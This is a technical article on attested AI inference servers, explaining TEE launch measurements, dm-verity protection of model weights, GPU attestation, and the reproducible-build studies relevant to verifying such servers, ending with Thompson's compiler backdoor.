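# Reproducible builds and the size of the trusted codebase in attested AI inference

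## What the hardware measures when an AI inference server starts

An attested AI inference server runs an AI model for its users and gives them signed evidence of which software it started with. It is usually a confidential virtual machine with one or more GPUs attached. The virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, which isolates its memory and execution in hardware. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host's operator cannot read it. As the machine starts, the processor and the first layers of software hash each component before it runs, which means calculating a short value that changes if the component changes. These hashes produce the measurement. The processor signs the measurement in an attestation report. The relying party, who must decide whether to send the server data, then compares the measurement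 with a reference value computed beforehand. Rebuilding a component from source helps the relying party only if that component is included in the measurement, directly or through another hash.

The GPU needs its own attestation report. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes an arrangement in which software on the CPU decrypts prompts and weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them over. Both devices hold the data unencrypted at some point, so both need a protected environment.

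Tinfoil, which sells inference from such machines, describes its boot order stage by stage in *Backend infrastructure*, from the firmware to the start of the inference server and its supporting services. The measurement relies on one small calculation, repeated many times.

### How a register accumulates hashes

The processor does not store a list of hashes. It has registers of fixed length and folds each new hash into a register by the rule

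R' = H(R || d)

where R is the register's present value, d is the digest (the hash) of the new component, || means writing one value after the other, and H is a hash function. Matter Labs, a software company that publishes a tool for this calculation, gives it in the same terms for Intel's run-time registers: concatenate two SHA-384 digests and hash the result. AMD's launch measurement chains SHA-384 hashes in a similar way. Software inside the machine cannot simply store a value of its choice. In the interface that the Linux kernel (2025) provides for Intel's registers, a write extends the register and cannot overwrite it.

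A toy example with two-digit numbers shows the effect. The register starts at 00, || joins two numbers into a four-digit one, and H is the remainder after division by 97. The digests are 12 for the firmware, 45 for the kernel and 30 for the kernel's settings.

1. 00 || 12 gives 0012, remainder 12.
2. 12 || 45 gives 1245, remainder 81.
3. 81 || 30 gives 8130, remainder 79.

The relying party expects the register to end at 79, a value that depends on both the content and the order of the measurements. If someone alters the kernel so that its digest becomes 46, the register's successive values are 12, 82 and 82. If the three digests stay the same but the kernel comes before the firmware, the values are 45, 50 and 83.

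With the toy hash, someone running the altered kernel could look for settings whose digest is 27, and the register would hold 79 again. The whole scheme depends on nobody knowing a practical way to do this with SHA-384.

Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so a relying party has to compute the expected value from known components in the right order. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* covers an open-source system for running containers in confidential machines. The system includes a tool that replays the measurement for this purpose.

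### One boot, component by component

Tinfoil starts its machines with a pinned version of OVMF, open-source firmware that does the job of a BIOS. The host chooses what firmware to load into the new machine's memory, but a component outside the host's control hashes it there. This component is a separate security processor on the chip in AMD's SEV-SNP, and the TDX module in Intel's TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's security processor keeps the running digest in a memory page that the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can see only as ciphertext and cannot modify.

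In a public cloud the provider often supplies the firmware, and the customer may not have the file. According to a talk at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source developer conference, a customer can still work out the hash in advance if the machine is on the customer's own premises, the provider's firmware builds reproducibly (the talk's example was AWS), or the customer brings the firmware. Other customers have to trust a hash they cannot work out themselves, though in the talk's words it "at least doesn't change".

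The next items are the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system with the programs that find and mount the real one) and the kernel command line (a string of settings that the kernel reads as it starts). SEV-SNP finishes its launch measurement before any of these are used, so their hashes must already be in memory. VPSBG, a hosting company that explains how to rebuild its firmware, describes firmware with a reserved area for the three hashes. The security processor includes that area in the launch measurement, and the firmware later checks the actual kernel, ramdisk and command line against the hashes before starting the kernel.

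On TDX, each boot stage hashes the next. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images*, written for a network of inference machines that uses the TON blockchain for payments, describes how the firmware hashes the kernel into the RTMR1 register, and a stub at the head of the kernel hashes the ramdisk and command line into RTMR2. Tinfoil's shorter account simplifies this by describing the CPU as measuring every stage. On TDX, the TDX module hashes the firmware, and software hashes the later stages. Firmware altered to record a false hash for the kernel would still be detectable, because its own hash would change and it cannot write to the register that holds that hash.

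The root file system holds the operating system's programs and drivers, and it sits on a disk that the host controls. Designs usually protect it by putting one hash of the whole file system on the command line. In COCOON's design, the initial ramdisk reads that hash and passes it to dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks a disk against a hash at every read. The ramdisk then mounts the file system read-only and switches to it. The dstack launch command that zkSecurity reproduces has a similar setting. Microsoft mentions that the hash can instead be built into the initial ramdisk, and says that the launch measurement must include the hash either way. If a design skips this step, a machine with the right kernel can pass attestation while running any application code.

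Tinfoil handles its settings in a similar way. A file called `tinfoil-config.yml` specifies the machine image version, the container images, the resources and the model. The kernel command line contains the file's SHA-256 hash, and during boot a program in the image checks the copy on disk against that hash.

The containers hold the inference engine, the software (such as vLLM) that loads the weights and answers requests. In Tinfoil's design, they enter the measurement through the configuration file, which fixes the exact container image only if it names the image by digest, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different one. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard published by the research organisation MITRE, calls for the SHA-256 digest of every container image so that it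 can be compared with an approved list. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* instead recommends putting the inference server inside the measured image itself.

The weights are by far the largest item, and the machine mounts them before it starts the containers. Tinfoil packages them as a read-only volume and writes the volume's root hash into the configuration file. The command line includes the hash of that file, the launch measurement covers the command line, and the processor signs the measurement. Different weights would therefore need a different configuration file and produce a different measurement.

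The table lists all the components. The TDX column follows COCOON's layout for the boot stages and Tinfoil's for the configuration, containers and weights.

| Component | Who hashes or checks it | Where the hash goes on SEV-SNP | Where the hash goes on TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | AMD's security processor, or the TDX module | Launch measurement | MRTD |
| Kernel | Host software supplies the hash and firmware checks it (SEV-SNP); firmware (TDX) | Reserved area in the firmware, so launch measurement | RTMR1 |
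| Initial ramdisk and command line | As above on SEV-SNP; stub in the kernel (TDX) | Same reserved area | RTMR2 |
| Root file system | dm-verity, at every read | Command line | Command line |
| Configuration file | Boot program in the image | Command line | Command line |
| Containers | Depends on how the configuration file names them | Configuration file | Configuration file |
| Model weights | dm-verity, at every read | Configuration file | Configuration file |

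### How dm-verity covers a disk that nobody has read yet

The weights load after the launch measurement is complete, so the measurement can contain only a cryptographic commitment to them, which dm-verity enforces. Tinfoil (2026) describes this method in a post on its packaging tool, Modelwrap, using 140 GB of weights as an example.

The tool cuts the volume into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one to 32 bytes. A 4 KB block has room for 128 hashes, so the tool packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single hash is left. A 140 GB volume has about 34 million data blocks. The levels above them have roughly 267,000 blocks of hashes, then 2,087, then 17, then one, whose hash is the root hash. When the inference engine reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the path up to the root, through at most four blocks of hashes. If anything on the path differs, the engine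 gets an error instead of the data. The hash tree adds just under 0.8% to the volume (1/128 of its size, plus 1/128 of that, and so on), and Tinfoil measured about the same.

The inference engine needs no changes. Tinfoil found that dm-verity made loading the weights at start-up take about 80% longer from a fast disk with nothing cached. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity is no longer involved and requests run at full speed. Packaging is a one-time job that took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB Kimi K2 model.

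dm-verity checks the weight files as the engine reads them, so a hostile host cannot alter the data between the check and the read. Checking a signature on the files beforehand would be simpler, but it would not prevent the host from changing the disk after the check passed.

An outsider can use the root hash to identify the weights only if they are public. In that case, anyone can download the same version of the model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, run the tool and compare the result. For a private model, the hash shows only that every user gets the same weights each time.

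### One value on AMD, five on Intel

AMD's report contains a single launch measurement. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what goes into it on Google's machines: the virtual firmware, the structure (though not the contents) of three special memory pages, and the starting state of each virtual processor, in sequence. The same software on a machine with more virtual processors therefore has a different measurement and needs its own reference value. When the measurement does not match the reference value, the relying party cannot tell from it which component changed.

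Intel's report has five registers. MRTD covers the firmware and is fixed once the machine has been built. RTMR0 to RTMR3 can be extended afterwards. RTMR0 covers configuration data that the firmware receives from the host, such as hardware description tables. Google's list for SEV-SNP has no equivalent of RTMR0. With five values, a relying party can tell that the firmware matches but the kernel does not, or approve a new kernel while keeping the old firmware.

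The contents of the registers vary between systems, though. Google Cloud starts its TDX machines through a boot loader, so RTMR1 holds the boot loader's measurement and RTMR2 holds those of the kernel and its command line. COCOON starts the kernel directly, so the kernel's measurement is in RTMR1. RTMR3 is free for the user. COCOON extends it with a hash of its configuration, dstack extends it with a hash of its container configuration, and Tinfoil's *Attestation document specifications* lists it as empty. Reference values for TDX are usable only with a description of how the machine boots.

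Tinfoil also has a combined format for releases that run on both SEV-SNP and TDX machines. It contains the SEV-SNP launch measurement, RTMR1 and RTMR2. It omits MRTD and RTMR0, and a separate format covers platform-specific registers. A relying party who checks only the combined values on a TDX machine checks the kernel and command line but not the firmware that measured them.

The hardware signature sometimes covers less than a customer may assume. Nothing in Google Cloud's list of SEV-SNP measurements covers the kernel. A virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, provides measurements of later boot stages, but Google notes that software rather than hardware attests these values. The virtual TPM's first register records a version number instead of the firmware binary, so that routine firmware changes do not break customers' checks. The relying party therefore trusts Google's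 software for everything above the firmware.

### What the GPU reports about itself

The processor's measurement does not cover the GPU, which has its own microcontrollers and firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted the traffic between the driver and an NVIDIA H100 to reconstruct how the card starts in confidential mode. The card's first security controller boots from code fixed in the chip. The driver then sends it further firmware, and the controller checks NVIDIA's signature on each image before running it.

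To attest the card, a verifier inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, including NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards that root and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It checks the chain, checks with NVIDIA's online service that no certificate has been revoked, and then requests the report. The report identifies the firmware and driver versions and contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed manifests of reference values for those versions and compares the report with them record by record. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

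One of the manifests is named "driver", which has caused confusion. In the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described compiling and loading a modified version of the NVIDIA kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. The user expected attestation to fail, but it passed. According to the answer in the thread, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly"; the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card), the fuses (settings burnt permanently into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto the card.

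The kernel driver handles the keys that protect traffic between it and the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the two agree on a master secret at start-up, and all of these keys derive from it. An H100 has six keys for the controller that manages the card, six for its security processor and 32 for the engines that copy data. CUDA, NVIDIA's user-level library, gets its own keys from the kernel driver. The driver also runs with full privileges inside the virtual machine, where prompts and weights are in plaintext before they are sent to the card. A modified driver could copy them out while the GPU's report still showed nothing wrong.

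So the CPU's measurement has to cover the driver. If the kernel module is in a root file system protected by dm-verity, and that file system's hash is on the command line, a modified module either fails to load or requires a different hash, which changes the measurement. The forum user reached the same conclusion, and NVIDIA lists drivers among the components that alter the measurements in its reference design when they change. This protection fails if the machine downloads or compiles its driver after boot, because the driver then appears in neither report. Both reports normally cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the card, since it is also part of the machine image. However, much of that firmware is closed, and an outsider can check only that its hash matches the one NVIDIA published.

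### How the two reports are joined

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the same machine produced both, because an operator could present reports from two different servers.

Tinfoil's software checks each GPU from inside the virtual machine during boot, using NVIDIA's own tool, and stops the boot if a check fails. The checking program is part of the measured image, so a relying party who accepts the CPU's measurement can infer that the GPUs passed. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* describes the same arrangement and notes that the result does not currently appear in the certificate that clients receive. Checking the GPUs at boot keeps the client's work small, but the client never sees the GPU's evidence and relies on a policy file in the image to define which firmware versions are acceptable. Anyone reviewing the image therefore has to review that file too.

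Other designs pass the GPU's evidence outside the machine. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for clusters of confidential machines, includes it in a combined report for each machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU report and details of the machine in the user-data field of the TDX report, so that Intel's signature covers both. That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it has to contain a hash instead of the full GPU report. Tinfoil's current format already fills this field with a 32-byte fingerprint of the server's TLS key and a second 32-byte encryption key, which let a client confirm that its connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.

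Spina and colleagues propose linking the CPU and GPU reports through their nonces, which needs no extra space. A nonce is a fresh random number that a verifier normally sends so that nobody can replay an old report. In their draft, the GPU's nonce must be calculated in a fixed way from the inputs to the CPU's nonce, such as the TLS key's hash and the verifier's challenge. The verifier repeats the calculation to check that both reports belong to the same session. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight GPU reports, and if any one fails, the whole machine fails. This seems the most convincing of the designs here for a relying party who does not want to depend on the operator's choice of policy, though Spina and colleagues label their GPU guidance informative and leave the protocol to implementers.

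When a server has several GPUs, the links between them also need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that encrypts both these links and the link to the CPU. In this set-up, the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

### What a launch measurement can miss

A disk that the server writes to cannot have a fixed hash, so it stays outside the measurement. Tinfoil offers customers optional encrypted volumes of this kind. The encryption prevents the host from reading or forging their contents, but the host can still replace the disk with an older copy. COCOON lists the same limitation. On an inference server, an older copy could give access back to someone who had been removed, or erase the latest entries from an audit log, without changing the measurement. *CVM-Store* (2026) adds a counter service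 outside the machine that rejects restored or cloned copies. At each start, the machine generates a new key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The user checks the report and only then sends the disk key, encrypted to that public key. With this design, users must trust one more service, and the machine must be attested again after every reboot.

Configuration that arrives later is harder to judge because some of it is harmless. COCOON divides its settings into a measured part and an unmeasured runtime directory, which holds values such as network addresses, model download locations and cache directories. Its documentation states that the unmeasured values cannot affect security or correctness, but confirming this requires reading the measured programs to see how they use those values. For example, COCOON's GPU documentation describes passing the model's dm-verity hash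 to the worker as a runtime variable, which the worker then advertises to clients. Elsewhere, the same page attributes model integrity to the configuration hash. Under the first description, a client cannot find the model's hash in a register and depends on measured software to report it correctly.

Clients of Tinfoil's inference service verify its request router, which runs in its own confidential machine, and the router verifies the machines that run the models. The list that ties each model to a source repository is compiled into the router, so the router's measurement covers it. But the router accepts the latest release from that repository after checking it against a public log. A new release of the model server can therefore start receiving a client's prompts without changing the measurement the client checked. The router publishes the release and measurement it currently accepts for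 each model. This is a reasonable way to deliver updates to ordinary customers, but two parties who have agreed on one exact version would have to verify the model's machine themselves or pin the release in the router.

Launch measurements also don't cover the commands a machine accepts while it runs. If the approved image contains a remote-login service, the measurement includes that service and matches the reference value, no matter who logs in later or what they type. Someone has to review the image to find flaws in what the approved software permits. zkSecurity's review of dstack therefore covered the machine's internal and external interfaces and their access control. NVIDIA's reference design disables remote and interactive login and requires separate approval for any emergency access. Some inference engines also generate and compile GPU code after they start, and no launch measurement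 contains that code.

An attacker who breaks in through a bug can also load new code into a machine without invalidating its measurement. Spina and colleagues propose to catch this with checks while the machine is running, every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the machine would hash the kernel's critical tables, list its loaded modules, and compare new processes and outgoing connections with an approved list. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough privilege can attach hooks to kernel functions without altering any of those tables, and that data leaving over a permitted connection looks like ordinary traffic.

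## Compiling the same source to the same binary

A measurement identifies a binary, not the source code that reviewers read. An operator could publish trustworthy source code for an inference server, run a different program, and give out that program's hash as the reference value, and attestation would still pass. Reviewers can rule this out directly by recompiling the source and checking that the result has the expected hash, but only if compiling the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical binary.

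*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the output. Levsen works on the Reproducible Builds project, a non-profit effort that began among the developers of Debian, a large Linux distribution. It started because anyone can read the source of free software, but most people install ready-made binaries and cannot tell whether these match the source. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) cites the attack on SolarWinds, which became public in December 2020. The attackers added malicious code to the company's Orion software during the build, so a review of the source would not have found it.

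Two programs that behave identically but differ in one byte have unrelated hashes. When a measurement is the only evidence, a rebuild must therefore match the original binary exactly to be of any use for verification.

### Why two honest builds differ

Compilers and packaging tools write details of the machine they run on into their output. Some of these details are unintended inputs, such as the time or the name of the build directory. Others are random, such as the order in which parallel tasks finish. The table lists the common causes of differing binaries and their remedies, mostly following Lamb and Zacchiroli.

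| Cause | How it gets into the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The `__DATE__` macro in C, or a documentation tool, inserts the day of the build | Leave the date out, or set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed one |
| Build paths | The `__FILE__` macro and debugging data record the directory where the build ran | Compiler options such as `-ffile-prefix-map`, or the same directory every time |
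| File order | The file system lists a directory in no guaranteed order, and the linker joins the files in that order | Sort the list first |
| Archive metadata | `.tar` and `.zip` files store each file's owner and modification time | Tell the archiver to write fixed values |
| Randomness | A tool walks through a hash table in random order, or records the order in which threads finished | Sort the results and fix the random seed |
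| Uninitialised memory | Padding between data fields keeps whatever was in memory before | Set the memory to zero |
| Floating dependency versions | The build downloads the newest compiler or library of the day | Name every input by its hash |

Timestamps are by far the biggest cause of differences between builds. Lamb and Zacchiroli consider them nearly worthless, since anyone can compile an old version today, and the build date does not show which version of the source was used. For file formats that require a date, the Reproducible Builds project defined `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, an environment variable that holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970, normally the time of the last change to the source. Tools that support it write that time instead of the current time.

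The toy register from the boot example shows how a build date can change the final value. The digests of the firmware and the settings are again 12 and 30, and the register should end at 79. The kernel is now a file of eight digits, with 2073 for the compiled code followed by the month and day of the build. Its digest is the remainder when the eight-digit number is divided by 97.

| Build | Kernel file | Kernel's digest | Register after each step |
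|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, 3 March | 20730303 | 45 | 12, 81, 79 |
| Reviewer, 4 March | 20730304 | 46 | 12, 82, 82 |
| Reviewer, 4 March, date fixed at 3 March | 20730303 | 45 | 12, 81, 79 |

The compiled code is the same in all three rows. In the middle row the reviewer has a mismatch and cannot tell from the number 82 whether a date or a backdoor caused it. If both sides agree to use the date of the last source change, say 3 March, the day of the build no longer affects the result. With real tools they would set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1772496000`, which is midnight UTC on 3 March 2026. This problem occurs in practice. The Linux kernel includes its build date in its version string by default, and it has its own setting for choosing that date.

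Other causes are harder to spot. The build system of PikePDF, a Python library, listed source files in whatever order the file system returned them, so the linker joined them in a different order on different machines. A Reproducible Builds report mentions a Rust library, `ahash`, with an optional feature that generates a random number during compilation.

Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a genome viewer, GBrowse, that did not build reproducibly because each build generated a new login secret. Everyone who installed the same package also had the same secret. The developers fixed both problems by generating the secret at installation.

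### Pinning what goes into a build

Even a deterministic compiler gives different output from different inputs. A Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container image, often installs a package without specifying a version, so the result depends on which version the distribution offers on the day of the build. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, recommend recording exact versions and cryptographic hashes for all dependencies, and describe tools that require developers to do so.

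Nix, a package manager, runs each build in a sandbox and accepts outside inputs only if the developer has specified their hashes. Bazel, a build tool from Google, sandboxes each build step and tracks the hash of each input. Yocto does a similar job for whole embedded Linux systems. mkosi assembles complete disk images from a distribution's packages, which is close to what a confidential virtual machine needs. Its settings can fix the date and the seed used to generate random disk partition identifiers, but reproducing the image also requires taking the packages from a fixed snapshot of the distribution's archive.

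A sandbox fixes the environment, but it can't stop a programming language from storing its data in random order, so *Nix* (2026), a paper on the package manager of that name, treats this variation as a separate category. Lamb and Zacchiroli also note that sealed environments slow builds down and restrict developers' choice of tools. They prefer to repair the compilers and build scripts so that only legitimate inputs can affect the result. For an attested server the two approaches work best together, since nobody can repair every tool in a large stack and a sandbox at least leaves fewer sources of variation to find.

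Debian records the inputs of each build in a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the exact source version, the version of every package installed for the build, and the hashes of the results. Others can use the file to recreate the environment, repeat the build and compare the results. Builders can also sign these files. Users who don't compile the source themselves can then check whether several independent builders reported the same hash, and an attacker would have to compromise about half of those builders to make a malicious hash look like the agreed one. Python has no equivalent yet. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) writes that Python's package index lacks a defined way to perform reproducible builds. Cannon adds that a record of the build tools would be useful even when builds are not bit-for-bit identical, because it would show who had used a tool that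 later proved to be compromised.

Build records lose their value if the inputs disappear. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, had confirmed that all of them were reproducible when it published them between 2018 and early 2026. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original set passed. Missing dependencies explained 76% of the failures to build. Anyone who expects to check an attested server again in a few years should therefore keep copies of the compiler and all the libraries, not just a list of their hashes.

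### How often attested software can be rebuilt

Wilde and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of whether outsiders can reproduce the measurements of software that runs in TEEs. They started with 232 applications from a GitHub list, Awesome SGX Open Source, and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. SGX is Intel's older kind of TEE, which isolates a single process instead of a whole virtual machine. They kept projects that run in a TEE or supply part of what runs there. Each project's code had to have changed since January 2020, and the project could not have been archived by the end of 2025 or carry a warning against production use. Marketplace products also had to be available without contacting the vendor first. This left 95 applications from the list and 21 from the marketplaces, for a total of 115 because one was in both groups.

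To check a build, an outsider needs the source code and a reference to compare the result with, either a published measurement or a released binary. Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked at least one of these: 59 had source code only, seven had a reference only, and 22 had neither. The counts in the tables give a share of 76.5%, which matches the 77% in the paper's body but not the 80% in its abstract. The obstacle for these projects was unpublished material, not compilers. The 59 with source code only, more than half of the 115, needed just a published hash or binary before someone could attempt the comparison.

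That left 27 deployments. Wilde and colleagues followed each project's public instructions for the latest release and compiled 25. The other two depended on software that was no longer available. Seven of the builds had the right measurement, including the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts. The researchers then wrote to the developers of the remaining 20 deployments, and three more builds matched after the developers supplied missing details. In total, ten builds matched, which is 37% of the 27 deployments and 8.7% of the 115.

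Results varied with the build tool. Wilde and colleagues left 31 academic projects, none of them reproducible, out of this comparison. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Main build tool | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

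The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the groups are very small. One fewer success in the top row would have lowered its rate from 43% to 29%. The comparison also cannot establish that the tools caused the successes. Developers who choose Nix probably already care about reproducibility, and the bottom row includes projects that failed because they never published a reference. Still, given how these tools work, it would be surprising if pinned inputs made no difference.

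The type of TEE made no statistically significant difference to reproducibility (p = 0.099). Wilde and colleagues reproduced six of 65 non-academic projects on SGX, four of 14 on AMD SEV-SNP and none of three on Intel TDX. They conclude that the difficulties do not depend on the hardware. That seems too strong, because 95 of the 115 deployments use SGX, and a test with so few SEV-SNP and TDX projects could easily miss a real difference. All four SEV-SNP projects with both source and reference matched without help, compared with three of 22 on SGX. Attested inference servers run on SEV-SNP and TDX, so the headline figure of 91% unreproducible may not describe them well. It may also understate their difficulties, since none of the cases the researchers describe involves a GPU.

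### What went wrong in particular projects

The SGX version of CCF, Microsoft's framework for confidential services that several organisations run together, compiled without trouble, but its measurement did not match because Microsoft's binary contained the directory path of its automated build system. After the developers disclosed the path, the researchers built in a directory of the same name and the measurement matched. The later version for SEV-SNP has a documentation page on reproducible builds, and the researchers reproduced that version without asking anyone. However, Microsoft's Confidential Ledger service still used the SGX version.

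The documentation for Gramine, which lets ordinary Linux programs run inside SGX, specified the wrong build environment. Wilde and colleagues followed it and built Gramine on Ubuntu 22.04, but the result did not match the official release. The developers had built that release on Debian 11, with particular dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables. Once all of these were the same, the build matched. A similar problem with Ternoa, a blockchain project, remained unsolved because its own developers no longer knew all the dependencies of their release.

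Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential contracts, has versions for SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX, which differ in how far outsiders can reproduce them. The SGX software includes a signature made with the developers' private key, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Users can read the source but have to trust the developers that the production machines run it. The SEV-SNP version comes with build instructions, and its measurement matched. On TDX, the initial measurement and one of the four other registers matched, but the remaining three did not. The developers never replied, and the cause is still unknown.

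Two more projects, SGX versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB, generate a new certificate during every build. The certificate is part of the measured content, so each build has a different measurement. A better design would have the server obtain its certificate after attestation, when the measurement is already complete.

Eleven projects had mismatches that nobody explained. The researchers examined two of them by hand. Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in SGX, gave different results depending on the build path and the build machine's file system. They recovered the original path from the published binary and built there, but the result still did not match. For MobileCoin, a payment network, they ruled out timestamps, paths, file systems and compiler randomness. The remaining possible causes include a different version of some library. When someone has both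 binaries, a tool like the Reproducible Builds project's diffoscope can unpack them and show where they differ. A hash alone cannot show this, so a publisher who wants others to reproduce a build should release the binary as well as its measurement.

### What the developers said

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them in academic posts. Only one called reproducibility a priority, and that person's organisation blocks a release if the build does not reproduce. Eight said it had little or no priority, although the paper's introduction gives the number as ten. Several had not thought of the term in this sense. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that others could replicate published results, and only three gave a definition close to the usual one.

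Half of the participants mentioned limited control over the build environment. In larger organisations a central team often runs the build servers, and a developer who wants a fixed path or a pinned compiler has to persuade that team. Cost seems to matter less. One project assigned an employee to the problem full time and had a reproducible build after five or six weeks. The developer who treats reproducibility as a priority estimated that it took 5% to 10% of the development budget over the years. The developer also said that customers tend to lose interest when they learn what verification involves, and are content with a checkbox.

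Two objections from the interviews deserve more weight. One participant argued that confidential virtual machines contain so much software that reproducibility becomes "virtually impossible to guarantee". The SEV-SNP results suggest otherwise, at least for the four products tested, but a server with GPU drivers and an inference engine contains far more software than most of these. Another participant pointed out a conflict with security fixes, since outsiders need the source code to check a corrected release, but the source also shows attackers the flaw before every user has installed the fix.

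Of the 62 people invited, 12 agreed to talk, which is too few to estimate how common any of these views are. They may also be more interested in the subject than the rest.

### Why Debian does so much better

*Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) reports that roughly 96% of Debian's about 37,000 source packages were reproducible in April 2026. Figures like this come from two testing systems, which measure different things.

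The older one is a stress test that builds each package twice, in deliberately different environments. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a second build with its clock set 18 months ahead, a different host name, language and kernel, and a reversed file order, among more than 30 variations. The project's status page for "forky", the next Debian release, shows 95.4% of packages passing on ordinary PC processors, 3.3% producing different output and 0.9% failing to build.

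The newer system rebuilds each binary that Debian distributes, using the environment recorded in its `.buildinfo` file, and checks whether the bits match. Levsen reported a match rate of 97.2% for forky in May 2026 and 95.6% for the current release, "trixie". The rate for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%, but this covers few packages, of which 15 failed. Gevers (2026), who writes for Debian's release team, acknowledges that some people call this the easy test, but argues that it is the one that matters to users. It is also the one that matters to a relying party, which needs to reproduce one particular binary and not to know whether a build with the clock set wrong would give the same result. The lower rate for security updates is a concern because an operator cannot put those updates off.

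Part of the gap between Debian's 96% and the 8.7% of Wilde and colleagues comes from what each counts. Debian publishes both source and binary for all these packages, but 88 of the 115 TEE deployments lacked at least one, so they failed before the compilation step. Debian's figure is more fairly compared with the 37% that matched among the 27 deployments that had both.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from record-keeping and sustained work. The three TEE projects that matched only with help lacked the kind of information that a `.buildinfo` file contains, and had no unsolved technical problem. Debian has had people working on reproducibility for 12 years, and Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible, and existing ones must not become less reproducible, before they can enter the branch that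 becomes the next release. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible may stay for now. SUSE made reproducibility an official goal for version 16 of its enterprise Linux, and 99.5% of 3,319 source packages were reproducible, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2025 report.

Without a common system, most rebuilds of Python packages don't match the originals. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun et al., 2026) tested two automatic rebuilding tools on 12,180 popular releases from Python's package index. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a program that removes harmless differences before comparing. It could show that 60.2% of the first tool's rebuilds from equivalent source, and 78.9% of the second's, were equivalent to the originals. Attestation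 requires exact hashes, but this program could still help. A reviewer who has the published package can establish that it is equivalent to the rebuilt one, then use the published package's hash as the reference value. The reviewer must then also trust the program not to overlook a difference that matters.

Debian's percentage applies to individual packages, but a server's measurement covers a whole system. Levsen gives the example of a computer with 2,268 packages, 60 of which could not be reproduced. If someone compiled all 2,268 from source and put them into one image, its hash would almost certainly not match the expected one. In practice, an image builder such as mkosi downloads Debian's finished binaries, so two people who use the same snapshot can get the same image hash without compiling anything. The matching hash shows which binaries are in the image, but the connection to source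 code would still be missing for those 60 packages. A claim that an inference server has a "reproducible image" should therefore come with a list of which components were compiled from source and which were downloaded. *Kettle* (2026) points out that a single non-reproducible component breaks the guarantee, and proposes running such builds inside a TEE that signs a statement of what it compiled.

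### When the compiler itself is dishonest

With a reproducible build, the relying party no longer has to trust the publisher's build machine or the people who operate it, but it still has to trust the compiler. Two reviewers who download the same compiler binary will get identical builds even if that compiler inserts a backdoor into everything it compiles. Reading the compiler's source code may not reveal the backdoor, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

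Thompson's attack relies on the fact that people normally compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of itself. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes into the output.
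3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and puts the original, clean source back.

From then on, a reviewer will find nothing wrong in the source code of the compiler or the login program. But the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every new login program it compiles and passes on both changes to every new compiler. In an attested server, the target might be the code that encrypts users' prompts. The measurement would match the reference value, because everyone who computed that value had used a descendant of the same compiler.

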